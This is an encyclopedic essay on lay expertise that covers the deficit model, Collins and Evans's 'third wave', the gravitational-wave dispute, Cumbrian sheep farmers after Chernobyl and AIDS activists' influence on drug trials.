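# Lay expertise and the dispute over who may judge technical questions

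## How sociologists came to ask who may judge technical questions

Lay expertise is relevant specialist knowledge that people have without formal scientific credentials. A farmer may know how sheep behave on open hills, or a patient may know how a disease progresses from day to day, when the scientists who advise the government do not. Sociologists of science have documented several such cases but disagree about what these cases imply for public decisions on technical matters.

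In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans described a practical dilemma. A government risks paralysis if it refers technical decisions to the widest democratic process, and popular opposition if it relies on expert advice alone. Their examples include whether to eat British beef, whether to prefer nuclear power to coal and whether to accept a quarry near one's village. Political decisions usually have to be made before scientists agree, so someone has to choose which experts to hear while they still disagree. Collins and Evans avoid the phrase "lay expertise" because, they argue, a layperson is by definition not an expert. They use "experience-based experts" for people whose specialist skill comes from experience and is not formally certified.

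### The deficit model

Sociologists use the term "deficit model" for the view that people reject expert advice because they lack scientific knowledge, and would accept it if they were taught more. They often cite *The Public Understanding of Science* as the standard example. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published this report in 1985, and a group led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer wrote it.

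Bodmer's group argued that wider understanding of science would make the country more prosperous and improve both public and private decisions. It discussed risk several times. It observed that a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm from whooping-cough vaccine caused considerable concern, while parents who knew they carried a genetic risk would often accept a 1 in 10 chance of having an affected child. The group also cited American surveys in which people who knew more about science were more likely to support it. In 1982, 49% of the most interested and knowledgeable fifth of respondents wanted more federal money for general scientific research, against 25% of the least attentive three-fifths. The group concluded from this contrast that scientists needed to explain the extent to which later technology depends on basic research.

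It is less clear that the group held the view its critics named. Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, traced the label to a draft paper that the sociologist Brian Wynne wrote for a workshop in Lancaster in May 1988, and found no real endorsement of the model in the 1985 text. Bodmer's group expected better understanding to lead to better decisions, but "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made". It left society to decide whether an end justifies the means. It also asked for research on whether understanding changes anything, which suggests that it did not take the answer for granted. However, nearly all the evidence submitted to the group came from people who worked in science, and the group's remarks on research funding come close to the position that Wynne attacked.

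Much of the criticism came from research that followed the report. A British research council funded eleven projects between 1987 and 1990. John Ziman, a physicist who had sat on Bodmer's group, said that a simple deficit model could not account for many of the results. The researchers disagreed over method. Nerlich quotes Martin Bauer as recalling that the volume which became the programme's summary left out the three projects with numerical data.

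Later statistical work gives the deficit model limited support. In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008), Allum, Sturgis and colleagues pooled 193 surveys from 40 countries. According to the UK Data Service, they found a small positive relationship between what people knew about science and how favourably they viewed it. A small correlation leaves most of the variation in attitudes unexplained, and correlation alone cannot show that teaching people science changes their attitudes.

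Wynne (1992), in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, drew on long interviews with hill farmers in the north of England who had received official advice about radioactive fallout. Wynne argued that people always receive scientific information from an institution with which they already have some relationship, and that they judge the two together. According to Wynne, the farmers considered whether earlier predictions had come true, whether the scientists took account of what other people knew, whether they admitted mistakes, and whom they worked for. People can sensibly ask these questions without knowing any physics, and learning physics would not answer them.

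Wynne studied one farming community, so his work cannot show how common such reasoning is, but a British survey from 2025 gives similar evidence. *Science for society* (2026), the Royal Society's return to the subject after forty years, reported 87% public trust in scientists who work for universities and lower trust in those who work for industry or government. The respondents knew the same amount of science whichever scientists they were rating, so something about the employer must have affected their answers.

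British officials had dropped the deficit model by 2000, at least in their public statements. A House of Lords committee criticised it that year, and the foreword to the Office of Science and Technology and the Wellcome Trust's *Science and the Public* (2000) described it as less relevant than before and looked forward to a model of "engagement". Practice changed more slowly. In *The lure of rationality* (2016), Simis, Madden and colleagues were still trying to explain why the model persisted among people who communicate science.

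### How scientific disputes end

The deficit model assumes that there is a settled body of knowledge that the public lacks. From the 1970s, a group of sociologists, almost all of them British at first, studied how scientists settle that knowledge. They called their field the sociology of scientific knowledge. Shapin recounts in *Here and Everywhere* (1995) that until then most academics had accepted that sociologists could explain scientific errors, or how scientists organise their work, but not why scientists hold the beliefs that count as true. The sociologists in the new field proposed to explain those beliefs in the same way as errors.

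In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's movement through the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light, and found none. Decades later Dayton Miller, using what physicists took to be the most sensitive instrument of its type, measured a drift of 11 kilometres per second and won a prize for it from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Most physicists nevertheless believed Michelson and Morley. Collins (1998), in *What's wrong with relativism?*, argued that a sociologist may not explain this by saying that Michelson and Morley were right. Physicists choosing between the results did not yet know that, and an explanation of how an argument ended cannot use the outcome as one of its causes. Collins calls this rule methodological relativism. It governs how sociologists investigate science and leaves open whether nature forces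 scientists' conclusions on them in the long run.

Sociologists who followed the rule concluded that evidence alone does not settle a scientific dispute, and that social processes help to settle it. Collins's main case is the search for gravitational waves, the very faint disturbances that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts when massive bodies move. In the late 1960s the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected them with large aluminium bars, at about a thousand times the rate physicists expected from the theory. Six other experiments failed to find them. By 1975 physicists had reached a consensus that Weber's claim was unfounded.

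Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, explained why six failures did not automatically outweigh one success. A gravitational wave detector is hard to build and run, and much of the skill is tacit, meaning that the people who have it cannot fully put it into words. A failure to detect the waves counts against Weber only if the experimenters did their work properly. The one reliable sign of proper work is that the experiment gives the right result. But the physicists disagree about whether the right result is "waves" or "no waves", so the argument can continue indefinitely. Collins called this circular problem the experimenter's regress.

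According to Collins, physicists escaped the circle partly through persuasion. A detector that found nothing could mean that there were no waves or that its builders lacked skill, and at first the critics allowed for both possibilities. *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins 1981) credits the physicist Richard Garwin with the first published rejection that did not. Others then wrote in the same tone.

Allan Franklin, of the University of Colorado, thinks the evidence settled the dispute. In *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010), he points out that Weber's critics exchanged data and computer programs and confirmed one another's results. They also ran Weber's preferred method of analysis on their own data and still found no signal. They could recover pulses of known energy fed into their detectors, which Weber could not do. Weber had also admitted a programming error that produced false coincidences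 between his two detectors, and had reported coincidences between recordings that turned out to be four hours apart.

Unless a test pulse acts on the bar as a gravitational wave would, it cannot prove that the detector works. In *Changing Order*, Collins (1985) argued that Weber could have held out longer by denying that the pulses acted this way. Collins does not hold that the critics were irrational, or that scientists can never replicate an experiment.

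The two accounts are closer than their tone suggests. Franklin gives good grounds for thinking that the physicists had strong reasons to reject Weber's claim. Those reasons did not persuade Weber, who defended the claim until his death in 2000, and one detail in Franklin's own history supports Collins. In 1976 Weber published a long reply to the critics, and no physicist tried to answer it. Weber's 1970 article was cited 149 times by other papers, while the 1976 reply was cited 14 times, three of them by Weber himself. By then physicists no longer thought his results needed a response. That is a social process, though it began with evidence. Showing that it occurred is not enough to show that social processes shape what scientists end up believing. The sociologist Stephen Cole maintained in 1992 that the field had not produced a single case study proving that stronger claim. Weber's case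 does not prove it either, since the physicists reached the conclusion that Franklin thinks the evidence supported.

Weber and these critics formed what Collins calls a core-set, the small group of researchers whose own experiments or theories bear directly on a disputed question. A core-set often has about a dozen members, or half a dozen teams. Its members hear every counter-argument and so remain uncertain for a long time. Other scientists follow the dispute through journals and conversation, which leave out most of the doubts, so they become certain sooner. As a result, the people who sound surest about a live dispute are often not the ones closest to it, an effect Collins and Evans call "distance lends enchantment".

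Disputes inside a core-set can last for decades. Physicists did not make a generally accepted detection of gravitational waves until 14 September 2015. The delay had little effect on people outside physics. But a government deciding whether a food is safe must act while members of the core-set still disagree, and in front of a public that knows science mainly from its finished results.

None of this implies that outsiders should help settle scientific questions about gravitational waves. Shapin had found that in nineteenth-century Edinburgh, local politics influenced what scientists reported about the structure of the brain. Collins and Evans accept this finding but argue that it would still have been wrong for those scientists to consult Edinburgh's politicians about anatomy. They concede that they cannot prove this and that it expresses a preference for a certain kind of society. In Physics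 Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), Collins complained of fellow analysts who took the new picture of science to mean that every contribution to a scientific debate was equally valid, and who used lay expertise to justify vaccine scares. Collins and Evans wrote their 2002 paper in response to such views. They accepted that technical decisions lose public acceptance when only certified experts make them (the "problem of legitimacy"), but they also wanted grounds for deciding where wider participation should stop (the "problem of extension").

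### Three questions in one

People arguing about experts and the public often fail to distinguish three issues: who knows something relevant, who has a right to decide, and who chooses the question to be answered. A proposal for a nuclear power station raises all three.

Reactor engineers know something relevant to technical questions about a reactor. A maintenance worker with no degree, or a farmer who knows where the rainwater goes, may also know something relevant. An astronomer probably does not, and Collins and Evans class scientists who speak outside their own specialism as ordinary citizens.

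People have a right to decide because they are citizens or because they will live with the result, whether or not they have technical knowledge. The engineers have this right on the same terms as their neighbours. Confusing knowledge with rights does harm, because officials may treat the farmer's observation about rainwater as one more opinion to count when they ought to check whether it is true. They may also dismiss a resident's objection because the resident cannot explain how a reactor works.

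Whoever sets the question does the framing, which means choosing what to ask and which assumptions to take for granted before anyone weighs the evidence. Bodmer's group, for example, asked why people who tolerate the dangers of private transport demand absolute safety from nuclear power. It mentioned that beliefs about the power of large organisations and the freedom of the individual might play a part, then turned to the public's poor grasp of comparative risks as a major cause. If the issue is the size of the risk, specialists in risk are the natural judges. A resident may instead want to know who will run the plant and whether they would admit to an accident. Wynne considers these reasonable questions, and a specialist in reactor safety has no special authority on them.

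Experts who choose the framing can therefore settle much of a decision before anybody votes, without saying anything false. Critics see this as a form of technocracy, or rule by technical experts over matters that belong to citizens. In the more familiar form, experts make the decision itself. All three questions are raised by the demand that nobody build superintelligence without the public's consent, where superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks.

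## Cumbrian sheep farmers and the fallout from Chernobyl

The hill farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, are the standard example of people with relevant knowledge whom officials ignored. They graze sheep on the fells, the open hills of the Lake District, and depend on selling lambs in late summer and autumn. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, government scientists told them that radioactive fallout would stop sales for three weeks, but the last restrictions ended 26 years later. Collins and Evans have since reinterpreted the farmers as experts without certificates. Wynne has objected to that interpretation, but both sides rely on his findings in Cumbria.

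### The ban and its extension

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Thunderstorms on 2–4 May and again on 7 May washed radioactive caesium out of the air onto the British uplands. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that on 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb. The official limit was 1,000. In early June a minister told Parliament that some hill sheep had higher readings but were not ready for slaughter, so that "no specific action is required at present" (Hansard, *Written Answers To Questions*, 1986).

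On 20 June 1986 the agriculture minister, Michael Jopling, banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in south-west Cumbria and parts of north Wales for 21 days. He told the Commons that caesium levels would diminish before the lambs went to market, and that he would shrink the restricted areas once tests confirmed "the expected fall" (Hansard, 20 June 1986). Scotland introduced similar restrictions four days later. On 3 July Jopling lifted the ban on more than 1,200 Cumbrian holdings and extended it by three weeks for the others (Hansard, 3 July 1986). On 24 July he lifted it on about 280 more and set no end date for the rest (Hansard, 24 July 1986). By September the restricted area in Cumbria had shrunk to a crescent of about 150 farms.

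Nisbet gives these figures for the first restrictions, in June 1986:

| | Farms | Sheep |
|---|---|---|
| England | 1,670 | 867,000 |
| Wales | 5,100 | 2,000,000 |
| Scotland | 2,900 | 1,358,000 |
| Northern Ireland | 122 | 53,000 |

They add up to almost 9,800 farms and 4.3 million sheep, about a fifth of the British flock. Wynne gave a British total of just over 4,000 farms, about 500 of them in Cumbria. The environmental organisation Bellona counts 2,144 farms in Scotland and combines 1986 and 1987 to reach a British total of about 10,000. Some of the disagreement probably comes from holdings that kept no sheep. Only 549 of the Cumbrian holdings that Jopling freed on 3 July had sheep, though that is still more than Wynne's total for the county.

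### Why the three-week forecast failed

Sheep excrete caesium quickly. Nisbet reports that the concentration in a lamb falls by half about every 12 days. If a lamb starts at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram and eats no more caesium, its level after *t* days is

1,500 × 2^(−*t*/12).

This falls below 1,000 after about 7 days and reaches about 450 after 21. On these figures a three-week ban looked cautious.

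In making the forecast, government scientists assumed that the lambs would stop taking in caesium because rain would wash it off the grass and into the soil, where it would stay. According to Wynne, they based this on studies of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium chemically so that roots cannot absorb it. The fells have acid, peaty soils. Scientists had studied how caesium sinks through peat and how peat erodes, but not whether caesium stays chemically mobile in peat. It does stay mobile, so the grass took it up again and the lambs ate the grass. Horrill and Howard (1991), in *Chernobyl fallout in three areas of upland pasture in West Cumbria*, found that most of the Chernobyl caesium was still in the top layer of soil, among the matted roots.

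A lamb that goes on eating caesium needs a different calculation. Halving every 12 days means losing about 5.8% of the caesium present per day, a loss rate of 0.058. Let *C* be the concentration in the meat and *i* the amount that each kilogram of meat gains per day from grass. Then

change in *C* per day = *i* − 0.058*C*.

The level stops changing when the daily gain equals the daily loss, which happens at *C* = *i*/0.058. A gain of 87 becquerels a day therefore holds a lamb at 1,500 for as long as the grass stays the same. If the caesium in the grass drops by a third, the lamb's level sinks towards the limit of 1,000 but never falls below it. If it drops by half, the level sinks towards 750, and the lamb takes about 19 days to get under the limit, compared with 7 on uncontaminated grass. The length of a ban therefore depends mainly on the caesium in the grass, which the official forecast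 had left out.

In the first years after the accident, Howard, Beresford and colleagues tested this in *A comparison of caesium 137 and 134 activity in sheep*. They left some lambs on contaminated hills and moved others to cleaner lowland pasture. The moved lambs lost half their caesium in about 10 days, while those left on the hills lost very little between the end of July and mid-September. So the scientists had been roughly right about how fast sheep excrete caesium, but wrong about the pasture.

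Howard and colleagues also found that more of the caesium in hill grass ended up in meat than lowland studies had suggested. The transfer coefficient, which is the concentration in the muscle divided by the amount the animal eats each day, was 0.79 days per kilogram, six times the lowland estimate. At 0.79, a lamb's meat stays at the limit if the lamb eats about 1,270 becquerels a day. On the lowland estimate, the lamb would have to eat about 7,600 a day to reach it.

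Ecologists later told Wynne's team that they had warned the government at the time, but that the physicists who dominated its advisory bodies did not listen. Wynne left this claim for further research, and people often overstate their own foresight. If the claim is true, the government erred partly in its choice of scientists, and consulting a wider range of certified experts could have prevented the mistake.

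On 24 May 1999 a minister told the Commons that he could not say when the uplands would be clear (Hansard). Smith, Comans and colleagues (2000) estimated in *Pollution* that some British restrictions might have to stay for another 10 to 15 years, making them last more than a hundred times longer than first estimated.

### What the farmers knew

Wynne's clearest example of the farmers' knowledge of sheep and land is the bentonite trial. Bentonite is a clay mineral that binds caesium, and scientists wanted to know whether spreading it on the fells would keep caesium out of the sheep. They fenced off plots, spread different amounts on each, and compared the sheep with others on untreated plots. The farmers pointed out that these sheep were used to roaming over open hills and would lose condition behind a fence, which would spoil the experiment. The scientists went ahead but, according to Wynne,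 later quietly abandoned the work for the reason the farmers had given.

The scientists who ran the tests confirmed in 1989 that the sheep had lost weight, but suggested that the bentonite might have caused it. Wynne objects in a note that they overlooked the fences as a possible cause. He does not report the weight of the sheep on the untreated plots. Those sheep were also fenced in, so their weight could help show whether the fences or the bentonite caused the loss. The farmers' warning was sensible and officials should have checked it, but it is less certain that the warning was correct than most retellings suggest.

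The evidence on grazing is stronger. Officials advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the valley pastures, where the grass was cleaner. Hill farms have very little valley grass and must ration it through the year. One farmer told Wynne's team that the flocks would have reduced it to a desert "in days", and that this would also have damaged the next year's lambs. Another recalled an official suggesting straw as feed, though the farmer had never known a sheep to eat it.

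Farmers also knew when lambs had to be sold. Once a farmer sells the first fat lambs, the rest have more grass and fatten faster, so holding them all back slows fattening across the flock. Nisbet adds that the decision depends on prices, disease, the condition of the breeding ewes and the farm's need for cash. Scientists nevertheless advised farmers to wait because they expected caesium levels to fall soon. Some who waited lost their compensation because they had not sold within the required period. Hansard shows that a member of the House of Lords raised part of this problem on 20 June 1986, the day of the ban, warning that lambs could become over-fat if it were extended beyond three weeks.

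Conditions also varied over short distances. Farmers described differences between farms in a single valley, and complained that officials thought "a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe". They knew from experience where their sheep grazed on the open fell. When scientists came to take samples, the farmers saw the readings change within a few paces. Two decades later, Beresford, Barnett and colleagues were still investigating why caesium levels differed so much between sheep of the same flock (*Factors contributing to radiocaesium variability in upland sheep flocks in west Cumbria*, 2007).

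A popular version of the story says the farmers predicted how long the contamination would last better than the scientists did. Waldman, in *The Physicist and the Shepherd*, writes that nuclear physicists predicted three weeks of contamination while the farmers "predicted years, if not a decade", and that the farmers were right. Wynne's 1992 study contains no such prediction. The farmers it quotes mostly criticise the scientists for predicting anything. One offered the theory that "we don't know" and thought the experts should have kept quiet and waited. In a 2011 BBC interview that Nisbet quotes, a Welsh farmer remembered presuming that the trouble would last "weeks or months".

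Some farmer may still have predicted lasting contamination in 1986, since Wynne's team did not write down everything that farmers said that year. But the early long forecast that survives in the record came from an opposition politician, Brynmor John, who told the Commons on 20 June that he understood the contamination might continue "for many years". By 8 February 1988, according to that day's Hansard, a landowners' group in north Wales was suggesting 30 years, but by then everyone knew that the first official forecast had failed. Wynne's evidence supports the claim that the farmers understood hill farming and that officials needed this knowledge to make workable rules. This is narrower than the popular version, in which the farmers understood radiation better than the scientists did.

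### The suspicion of Sellafield

Many farmers also doubted that the caesium came from Chernobyl. Sellafield, a large nuclear reprocessing complex, stands on the Cumbrian coast near the crescent of restricted farms. In 1957, when the site was called Windscale, a reactor there burned for days and spread iodine and caesium over much the same hills. The authorities kept much about the fire secret, and more came out only after 1987.

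The farmers supported their suspicions with arguments. The map scientists made from vegetation samples showed remarkably high caesium near Sellafield and did not fully match the one they calculated from rainfall. The ministry said there had been no significant contamination before Chernobyl. When farmers asked for measurements taken on the fells before the accident, it sent them figures from after the accident and then figures for the coast. Some farmers concluded that the ministry was hiding its results, and others that it had never tested the fells.

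Jopling had told the Commons on 20 June that the isotopes showed Sellafield was not the source. Fallout contains two radioactive forms of caesium: caesium-137, which loses half its radioactivity in about 30 years, and caesium-134, which does so in about two. Chaplow's *Post-Chernobyl UK radiocaesium surveys* puts the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 in the Chernobyl fallout at about 2 to 1 in 1986. Caesium from Sellafield was usually older and had a ratio nearer 10 to 1, because most of its caesium-134 had already decayed. Caesium from the 1957 fire had almost no caesium-134 left. The caesium in the lambs had the same ratio as the Chernobyl fallout.

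The same measurement can also show how much of the caesium is older. Suppose a patch of soil in 1986 contained 100 units of caesium-134 and 400 of caesium-137. If all the caesium-134 came from Chernobyl, then about 200 units of the caesium-137 came with it, and the rest was already there.

Beresford, Howard and colleagues (1992), in *The uptake by vegetation of Chernobyl and aged radiocaesium*, calculated that 59% of the caesium-137 at one site in the restricted part of Cumbria, and 44% at another, was older than the accident. Horrill and Howard calculated the older share as 17%, 38% and 34% for their three pastures. Wynne reports that officials came to accept that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl.

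The farmers who told Wynne's team that the caesium "was here before" were therefore partly right, and the ministry's assurance about the years before 1986 is hard to defend. But Chernobyl supplied between 41% and 83% of the caesium-137 at these five places, so the farmers who said that none of it came from Russia were wrong. The older caesium includes fallout from nuclear weapons tests as well as the Windscale fire, and the percentages do not separate the two. More of the older caesium had sunk deep into the soil, so plants took up less of it. Without Chernobyl the government would probably have had no reason to restrict the farms, though nobody had measured the fells beforehand to check.

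### Wynne's explanation

Wynne wanted to know why the farmers rejected an isotope test that almost every scientist involved accepted. His team did more than 50 interviews of one to two hours each with farmers, farmers' wives, officials, scientists and others. Peter and Jean Williams did most of the interviewing, and Wynne joined them about 12 times. They visited some people repeatedly and went to public meetings and livestock markets. Wynne does not say how many farmers held each view.

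When the interviewers asked farmers why they doubted the test, many talked about the 1957 fire. The team did not at first recognise this as an answer. Wynne later realised that the farmers distrusted what the authorities said about Sellafield because the authorities had misled them about Windscale at the time of the fire.

The scientists' certainty made matters worse. Hill farmers are used to weather and prices they cannot control, and Wynne thinks they would have respected an admission of ignorance. Instead they heard that the fallout would have no effect, then that the effect would last three weeks, and nobody admitted a mistake in between. The farmers could also see how rough the measurements were. One described a day when 13 or 14 sheep out of several hundred failed the test. The inspector retested those, and only three failed again. The farmer had reason to doubt the result, because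 retesting only the failures can lower the count but never raise it.

Wynne also argues that trust depends on social identity, meaning people's sense of who they are and which groups they belong to. The farmers saw themselves as specialists in a craft they had learned from their parents. Officials treated hill farms as if they were all much the same, so to a farmer, accepting their advice meant accepting that the craft had no value. Identity could also help the authorities. Sellafield employed about five thousand people, including farmers' relatives and neighbours, and farmers who blamed the plant in private would not say so to journalists.

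This last step is the hardest to establish. The scientists had been wrong twice within three months, which alone was reason to doubt them a third time. Farmers may have kept quiet in public to protect their relatives' jobs, however they saw their own identity. Some farmers also accused the scientists of having known all along that the contamination would last, while others, or sometimes the same ones, accused them of arrogant ignorance. Wynne acknowledges that the two charges contradict each other if taken literally, and reads both as ways of defending a threatened identity. A less sympathetic reader could call them inconsistent. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a book modelled on Wynne's study, took similar interviews to show mainly that local people had great difficulty understanding science and distrusted experts.

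That reading fits the farmers' ideas about isotopes better than their complaints about grass and fences, where the officials lacked knowledge. It also does not easily explain why farmers trusted some scientists and not others. They thought well of the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, whose researchers lived nearby, listened to them and admitted what they did not know. Wynne concluded that scientific institutions should state the limits of their knowledge and let people who know the local conditions criticise their work.

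### How the controls ended

Relations first improved over the testing of live sheep. On 18 August 1986 the government introduced Mark and Release, a scheme that let farmers move sheep out of the restricted areas. An inspector held a radiation detector against each animal and marked it with paint if the reading was too high. The farmer could sell a marked sheep, but nobody could slaughter it until it had spent time on cleaner grazing. The price of marked sheep collapsed. Wynne reports that lowland farmers bought them cheaply, waited for the caesium to leave the animals' bodies and sold them at a large profit.

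Hill farmers disliked the paperwork, but they had reasons to support the testing. In 1989 inspectors checked more than 11,000 carcasses at slaughterhouses and found none above the limit, which helped reassure customers. According to Nisbet, farmers assisted the monitoring teams and discussed the readings with them, which restored some of the farmers' dignity. Nisbet calls the arrangement "co-expertise", because local people and specialists took measurements and interpreted them together. The farmers came to trust local officials and visiting scientists as individuals, but they continued to distrust central government.

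In 1997 the National Radiological Protection Board, a public body that advised on radiation, asked farmers and others about alternatives to the scheme. The options included improving the upland pasture, bringing in clean feed, testing at markets, and dosing sheep with Prussian blue, a pigment that stops the gut absorbing caesium. Farmers or other groups rejected many of them as too costly, harmful to protected landscapes or bad for the image of hill lamb. Nisbet, who helped to run the exercise, counts it a success because it included so many views, but it came eleven years after the accident and left the farms under the same controls.

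By then few Cumbrian sheep were failing. According to *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (Wearne, 2012), a paper for the board of the Food Standards Agency, the only failures in England after 1991 were four sheep on one farm in 2004. The controls continued partly because the agency would free a farm only after its whole flock had passed a summer test two years running, and it lacked the staff to test every flock. The 26 years that the rules lasted therefore overstate how long Cumbrian lamb was reaching market above the limit.

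In the summers of 2010 and 2011 the agency measured sheep on 78 farms, straight off the hills, when their caesium levels were highest. *An Assessment of Radiocaesium Activity Concentrations in Sheep in Restricted Areas* (Field, 2011) reports that only four farms had any animal above 1,000 becquerels per kilogram. The highest reading, 1,433, came from a Cumbrian fell and was almost as high as that of the lamb of May 1986. On the same farm, sheep that had spent up to three months on enclosed land near the farmhouse reached 354 at most. The agency also asked 57 Welsh farmers how they prepared sheep for market, the kind of knowledge that officials had ignored in 1986. Of these farmers, 67% said they fattened the sheep first, mostly on improved pasture.

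Field then considered how much radiation a person would receive in a year, rather than how much caesium a single sheep contained. An adult who ate 20 kilograms of lamb a year, all of it at the caesium limit, would take in 20,000 becquerels and receive a dose of 0.26 millisieverts. The usual dose limit for members of the public is 1 millisievert a year. For people who ate that much lamb from a single restricted farm, Field estimated doses from under 0.05 to 0.21 millisieverts without controls.

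The old rule could also pick out the wrong farms. People eat meat from many sheep over a year, so their intake depends more on the average than on the most contaminated animal. One Welsh farm had no sheep above 896 but an average of 506. A Cumbrian farm had a sheep at 1,060 but an average below 262. The Cumbrian farm broke the limit, although its regular customers would have taken in about half as much caesium as the Welsh farm's.

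The agency proposed to end the controls and consulted the public. All the Cumbrian farmers whom their union asked were in favour, but several Welsh farmers objected. They accepted that the meat was safe but feared that shoppers would not believe it, and that the reputation of Welsh lamb would suffer. The agency could not answer this objection with its dose estimates, because it concerned how customers would behave. The agency promised to work with the farming unions and the meat industry to explain the decision. On 1 June 2012 it lifted the remaining controls, which covered 8 farms in Cumbria and 327 in north Wales. It had received no complaints from consumers when national television covered the plan.

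## AIDS activists, long COVID patients and medical research

The hill farmers of Cumbria had little power over the scientists who advised them, because the scientists could continue their work without the farmers' agreement. People with AIDS in the United States had more power, because researchers could not test a drug without patients willing to take it. Many also belonged to gay communities that already had newspapers, organisations and experience of political campaigning. By the early 1990s, activists with no scientific training sat on the committees that decided which AIDS trials the government would fund. Epstein (1996), in *Impure Science*, traced how they gained those seats.

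### Few drugs and slow trials

On 20 March 1987 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States, approved AZT. It was the first licensed drug to act against HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. HIV reproduces by copying its genes into DNA, and AZT resembles a building block of DNA closely enough that the virus can use it instead, which halts the copying. The manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, charged $8,000 to $10,000 a year for the drug. Many patients could not tolerate it. In the main trial, 24% of those who took AZT developed anaemia and 21% needed blood transfusions.

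Other drugs were years away, since a new medicine typically took six or eight years to meet the FDA's requirements. The government had promised to have 1,000 patients in its AIDS trials by the start of 1987, but in April it had 350. Trials also excluded people whose laboratory results fell outside set limits. They often excluded people who took other medicines, which ruled out many people with AIDS because they were treating several infections at once.

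In May 1986 John James, a former computer programmer who published the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, estimated how many deaths would result from delaying an effective drug. He assumed that deaths were doubling every year. The total would then quadruple in two years, so three-quarters of all deaths up to that point would have occurred in those two years. James concluded that if doctors had to wait two years for a drug already known to work, most of the deaths would have been preventable. But the evidence for AZT then consisted of a six-week study of 19 patients with no comparison group. The drug turned out only to postpone deaths for a time, so James's figure was far too high, though his point about delay holds for any drug that saves some lives.

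### What the placebo was for

A controlled trial compares patients who take a drug with similar patients who do not. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so differences in health and circumstances tend to even out. The comparison group often takes a placebo, a dummy pill that looks like the drug. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, so their hopes cannot influence what they report.

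In the main AZT trial, 145 patients took the drug and 137 took a placebo. By September 1986, 19 patients on the placebo and one on AZT had died. If AZT had no effect, the chance that at most one of those 20 deaths would fall in the AZT group is less than 1 in 100,000. The board monitoring the results concluded that it would be unethical to keep anyone on the placebo.

Douglas Richman, who helped run the trial, argued that without a placebo group, doctors would probably have discarded AZT. For the first six weeks, patients taking it caught as many infections as those on placebo, while its side effects were obvious. He also listed three antiviral treatments that doctors had praised from experience but placebo-controlled trials later showed to be harmful.

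For patients, a trial was often the only way to get a promising drug. Researchers could show that AZT saved lives only if enough people on the placebo died. They also barred participants from taking other medicines. In some later trials, these included drugs to prevent the pneumonia that killed many people with AIDS. One man who learned he was on the placebo said he had not agreed to donate his body to science, and secretly took a drug from the underground market.

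Other participants pooled their pills so that each would get at least some of the drug. In Miami, patients opened the capsules and tasted them, because AZT was bitter and the placebo sweet. After Burroughs Wellcome made the placebo bitter too, patients took their pills to chemists for analysis.

This behaviour made sense for each patient but could make the trial slower. Suppose a drug halves the risk of illness from 20% to 10%, and 30% of the placebo group secretly take it. The placebo group's risk falls to 17%, and the difference between the groups shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7. Researchers would then need nearly twice as many patients to detect it with the same confidence. Sharing usually makes a drug look weaker than it is, but John Lauritsen, a writer who denied that HIV causes AIDS, pointed out that broken blinding could have the opposite effect, since staff who knew who was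 on AZT might give those patients better care. It is not clear how common cheating was, though blood tests in a later AZT trial suggested that very few patients on the placebo were taking the drug.

The activist Martin Delaney used the cheating as an argument for reform. Ellen Cooper, who ran the FDA's antiviral division, feared that nobody would join a trial if they could get the drug elsewhere. Delaney told a meeting of infectious disease specialists in 1988 that restricting access to drugs was ruining the trials, because it filled them with desperate people who had every reason to break the rules. If such people could get drugs outside the trials, he argued, those who still volunteered would be more likely to follow the protocol.

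### How activists won a hearing

Delaney ran Project Inform, a group in San Francisco that advised patients on treatments. The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), founded in New York in 1987, was better known for its protests. In October 1988 it helped bring more than a thousand demonstrators to the FDA's headquarters. Protest got activists into meetings, but they still had to persuade the scientists there. In a 1995 article, Epstein identified four ways they did this. Other scholars have used the analysis widely; in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, Joubert counted 1,654 citations of the article by June 2024.

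Activists began by learning the language of biomedicine. Mark Harrington of ACT UP had studied German critical theory and was writing film scripts. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Richman recalled that an early lecture by Harrington contained mistakes he would have punished a medical student for, but he came to regard Harrington as a sophisticated and important contributor. Collins and Evans would call the competence he acquired interactional expertise. The activists also learned from Iris Long, one of ACT UP's main teachers, who had worked as a pharmaceutical chemist for twenty years.

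They also spoke for the patients the trials needed. Jim Eigo, an ACT UP member with a background in the arts, told a 1990 conference of trial specialists that a New York site had screened 150 people with AIDS for a study of a new drug, ddI, and found three eligible. Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's AIDS research, said that activists probably had a better feel than the investigators for what would make a trial workable. This knowledge came from experience, like the Cumbrian farmers' knowledge of grazing. In Wendel-Hummell and Coulter's *Interview with Steven Epstein*, Epstein describes the activists' expertise as a hybrid of such experience and knowledge taken over from the official experts.

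A third approach combined ethical arguments with arguments about method. Black and Latino people made up 42% of American adults with AIDS but only 20% of the participants in government trials. People who injected drugs made up 28% of cases and 11% of participants. Activists called this unfair, because trials gave access to new drugs, and also unscientific, because a result from white gay men might not hold for everyone else. The scientific argument was plausible but harder to establish. Fauci thought researchers could find out whether a drug acts against the virus by testing it on people from one street in Manhattan, though how best to use the drug in different groups was a separate question. In 1991 a study in veterans' hospitals suggested that AZT might work less well in minority patients. Researchers went back to earlier trials and found no such difference. They could make the comparison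 only because those trials had included some minority patients.

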